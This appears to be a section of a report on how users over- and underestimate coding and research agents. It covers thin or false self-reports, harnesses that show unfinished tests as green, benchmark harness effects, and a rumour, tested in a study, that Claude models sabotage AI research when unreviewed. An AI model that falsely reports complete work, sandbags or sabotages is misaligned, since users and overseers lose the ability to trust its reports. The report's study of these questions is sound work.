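Agents most directly lead users to believe that they search thoroughly by falsely reporting that a search was complete. Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents make such false reports, and the experiments on advice measured how readily people accept a confident answer. It is an inference that people then come to trust the agent's searches in general.

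Even an accurate report from an agent gives the reader little basis for judging its work. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026) describes a study of 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls, or about 61 per session. The agents' closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover about a fifth of the full record. When an agent abandoned its original plan, its report tended to drift back towards that plan. Because their own validation check failed, the researchers call the reports thin rather than false. A summary should leave out most actions, but a reader can't tell from it whether the agent skipped something important.

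The software around an agent can also make an unfinished check look like a success. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes set-ups in which a test runs out of time, the software records no failure, and the display turns green. Zafar, who builds tools for coding agents, recommends a separate result for checks that did not finish. The account is based on a practitioner's observation and does not measure how often this happens.

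Early success on small problems could also lead users to overestimate an agent. A solver that occasionally drops a branch still succeeds almost every time on a shallow problem, so a new user may see no failures for weeks. Suppose an agent completes 20 small tasks in a row. If its true success rate were below 86%, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The user therefore has good reason to trust it with another small task, but almost no evidence about how it would do on a task ten times as deep. This report has no data on how far users extrapolate from early successes.

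Published successes give a distorted picture when the failures stay private. For example, knowing that the model received about 4,000 problems changes how one reads the 372 successes in OpenAI's October mathematics release. Users' own posts can create the same distortion. Suppose 1,000 people try an agent on a hard task and it works for 50 of them. If half of those 50 post about it, but only one in 50 of the others does, readers will see 25 successes and 19 failures. The agent will seem to work 57% of the time instead of 5%. These posting rates are invented, and the effect on readers is also an inference.

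A benchmark score can mislead when people quote it without its test conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. Golev (2026) points out in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that public rankings of coding agents typically give the model's name and score but often include little information about the harness.

The missing detail doesn't always affect the score much. Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by no more than 8 points, but tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with five models and nearly 500 tasks. The most elaborate harness and the simplest had equivalent success rates, within a margin of five points, though a third harness did worse.

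Chance also affected the results. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome for 13% of tasks, or about six, and rerunning the same set-up changed the outcome for the same share. A lead of a few tasks in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. It is also unclear whether readers of rankings allow for this.

### A rumour of sabotage

Distrust can also spread ahead of the evidence. On 24 November 2026, the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage research "at every stage" and offered software for sending such work to other models. Two days later, another user presented training curves comparing Claude with a Gemini model as confirmation, in a post that reached 1.2 million views. *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the evidence consisted mainly of screenshots and individual reports until a first study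 appeared at the end of the month.

Users had some reason to suspect Claude of sabotage. *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (MadRobot, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work but admitted that in June it had hidden limits on AI research in its model Fable 5. Users may also suspect sabotage when a model abandons a project, but giving up is not evidence of a hidden plan. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, another model, Mythos 5.2, gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests.

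A model's confession of sabotage is no better as evidence than its report that "all tests pass", since both are the model's own account instead of a record of its work. Cornelißen cites a warning from Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, that a model will nearly always apologise after a long and disappointing session, even for good decisions.

The training curves compared two models on one project, where the models could differ for many reasons. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, 2026) kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only what the prompt said about how people would use the code. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, had to write faster programs for graphics chips. In the other, it had to find and fix a bug that Du had planted in a script for training a small language model.

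According to Zafar, the final version of the study covers 855 sessions and four prompts. The first prompt contained only the task. The second added that the code would become training data for a new model. The third and fourth included both of these, but the third also said that no human would review the code, while the fourth said that an engineer would review every line and sign off on it by name. Claude's opinion of its work did not count towards the result. A graphics program passed only if it compiled, gave correct results on new random inputs and ran faster than the original. To test the bug fix, Du reran the repaired script and checked whether the new model learned as well as it did with a clean script.

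The results changed as the study grew.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Graphics programs, first run, 8 network designs | 92% passed with the plain prompt, 69% with the prompt about unreviewed training data |
| Graphics programs, larger run, 36 designs | 7% lower with the unreviewed prompt (95% confidence interval from 25% lower to 11% higher) |
| Graphics programs with a 60-minute limit | About nine in ten passed with every prompt |
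| Planted bug | Claude repaired it in all 162 sessions |

The first result is weaker evidence for the rumour than it looks, because those sessions had a 20-minute limit. Cornelißen reports that 39% of sessions with the unreviewed prompt reached the limit, compared with 5% with the plain one. The limit affected sessions with the unreviewed prompt more because they took longer. Even with the 60-minute limit, they ran 25% longer and took 22% more turns.

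Claude therefore did respond to the wording in a way that disadvantaged the user, but it did so by working more. Du argues that a model holding back its effort would not be expected to do this, and suggests that Claude may have spent the extra time checking its code. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a model could also work hard to insert a subtle flaw. The tests would catch a flaw that made a program wrong or slow, but might miss other kinds.

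Comparing prompts also cannot detect sabotage that occurs regardless of the wording. Both tasks involved machine learning, so a model that sabotaged all such work would do equally badly with every prompt. The high success rates are better evidence against this version of the rumour. A run of 162 repairs without a failure is hard to reconcile with sabotage "at every stage". However, such a run is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%, and every session used the same kind of short repair.

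Cornelißen notes that the early version also did not test Fable 5.2, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited, or any other company's model. It had no tasks unrelated to AI, which would have shown whether Claude works longer whenever nobody will review the result. The study gives good reason to doubt the broad accusation against Opus 5.5, but it can't settle every claim about every Claude model. Someone with suspicions about their own project would learn more by running the same task several times in new sessions, changing one thing, and measuring the result separately from the time it takes.

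### Do users also underestimate agents?

Agents improved so quickly in 2026 that an accurate belief about their abilities could become far too pessimistic within months. Anyone who still judges agents by their scores of under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, or by the slowdown METR measured in early 2025, is probably underestimating them.

There is little direct evidence on how common such underestimates are, but research on human advice gives a reason to expect some. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate. Their participants did the opposite with AI, but they were answering only obscure film questions, and experienced professionals may hold on to their opinions more firmly in their own field.

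A bad first experience could also produce a lasting underestimate. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks will fail both of a user's first two tasks 16% of the time. A user who gives up at that point won't see any results that could correct the underestimate, and won't find out when a later model does better.

Users can more easily correct an overestimate of an agent's ability to solve problems than an overestimate of how much work it has checked, because a program that crashes or a proof that fails its check is hard to ignore. If a review misses a defect, the user may learn about it months later or never, and until then the review looks like a success, so the overestimate can last much longer. The same person can therefore underestimate what an agent can solve and overestimate how much of a codebase it has examined.
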